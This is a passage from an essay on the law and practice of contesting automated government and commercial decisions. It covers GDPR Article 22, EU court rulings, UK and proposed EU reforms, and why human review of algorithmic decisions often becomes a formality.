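Caputo treats being able to understand government only as a precondition for holding it to account. An AI assistant might help the widow find the definition of income and draft a strong objection to it, but she would still need somewhere to send the objection. His argument therefore weakens the case against using AI in government, but it doesn't support the view that following the rules is enough, since the point of making decisions easier to examine is to let people challenge them.

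### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to challenge automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, an organisation may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone solely by automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

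The exceptions resemble two of the philosophical theories, since contract and explicit consent are forms of agreement and authorisation by law is at least formally democratic. Nothing in the article makes a system's compliance with its own rules a reason to allow it, so an organisation that proved its software always followed its rules would still need one of the three grounds.

Organisations can try to avoid Article 22 by splitting up the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay, and lenders use the scores to decide on loans. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise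 the lender making the decision would be unable to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to. The judgment places the duties on whoever actually exercises the power to decide.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned how well an automated decision must be explained. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her a bad credit risk. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the credit company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, but not to send her a complex formula. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal trade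 secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

A formula is what an expert would need to check that a decision followed the rules. The ruling therefore distinguishes publishing the rules from giving the affected person a reason she can use, which a defender might treat as the same thing.

### Relaxing the rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then loosened this part of it. Article 22 had allowed organisations to automate significant decisions only under three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that generally allow such automation, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act defines a decision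 as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so the rules should still apply when an official merely clicks "approve".

The British approach drops most of the advance test of whether an organisation should automate at all, and relies on safeguards afterwards. This trade-off is reasonable only if people use the safeguards and the safeguards work.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, its policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warned that a company could then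 justify automation by designing its business to depend on it. For example, a lender could dismiss its loan officers and then argue that it needs automated decisions because it has no staff to make them.

The member states, negotiating in the Council, were more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, describes a draft that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But the draft moves the Commission's idea into a recital, which states that an automated decision should be able to count as necessary even if a human could make it. As Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains, recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but don't bind them as its articles do. The Council's draft would therefore preserve the structure of Article 22 but might still weaken it in practice.

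The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the main changes to the GDPR and lists none to Article 22, which suggests that the Council kept roughly to its April approach. This is weak evidence, because drafts kept changing. For example, a separate provision on AI moved to a recital in May and back to the main text in September, according to the European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once its members agree their own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

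People can also keep a legal right but lose its practical use. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, gives the example of people who work through online platforms, who are entitled to human review of automated decisions under a separate EU directive. If their rights to information under the GDPR were weakened, they would keep that entitlement but have less evidence to bring to a review.

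### When human review is a formality

All these laws rely on a human reviewer, but a reviewer can be there in name only. Suppose the council requires an official to approve every refusal. If the program refuses 20,000 households and she has 20 seven-hour working days to review them, she can spend about 25 seconds on each. She will probably approve nearly all the refusals, and the council can then truthfully say that a person made every decision.

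The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar arrangement in 2023. Uber had removed several drivers from its platform after software flagged them for possible fraud, and it argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on Article 22. European data protection authorities likewise advise that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Without that condition, any company could avoid the article by having an employee routinely approve the software's decisions.

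In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies do harm by reassuring the public about systems that agencies shouldn't be using. He would require agencies to justify their use of an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

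Green's pessimism fits Michigan, where many fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved. It fits Allegheny County less well, because the child-protection staff there could consult other records and were less likely to follow a faulty score.

Reviewing refusals only on request would give the official more time for each one. If 1,000 of the 20,000 refused households asked for a review, the same official would have over eight minutes for each, and the household would usually tell her where to look. But the other 19,000 would get no review, and some of them wouldn't know they had grounds for one. Lazar's point about the wider public matters in practice here, because a charity that can see how the council defines income can find the error on behalf of people who never complained.

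An agency could also test its reviewers by adding files with deliberate mistakes to their queue, holding back the resulting letters, and counting how many mistakes they catch. This would be more informative than the share of decisions they overturn, since a low share could mean either that the software makes few mistakes or that the reviewers aren't checking.

Even when the rules require a hearing, following them doesn't guarantee that an official considers the household's argument. The council could write safeguards into the rule set, so that the program can't issue a final refusal until it has sent reasons, received the household's reply and recorded an official's review. This would be an improvement, because a busy office couldn't skip a step. But the program can check only that the official opened the file and pressed the button, not whether she read the widow's argument about her lodger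 or whether any argument could have changed the official's mind.
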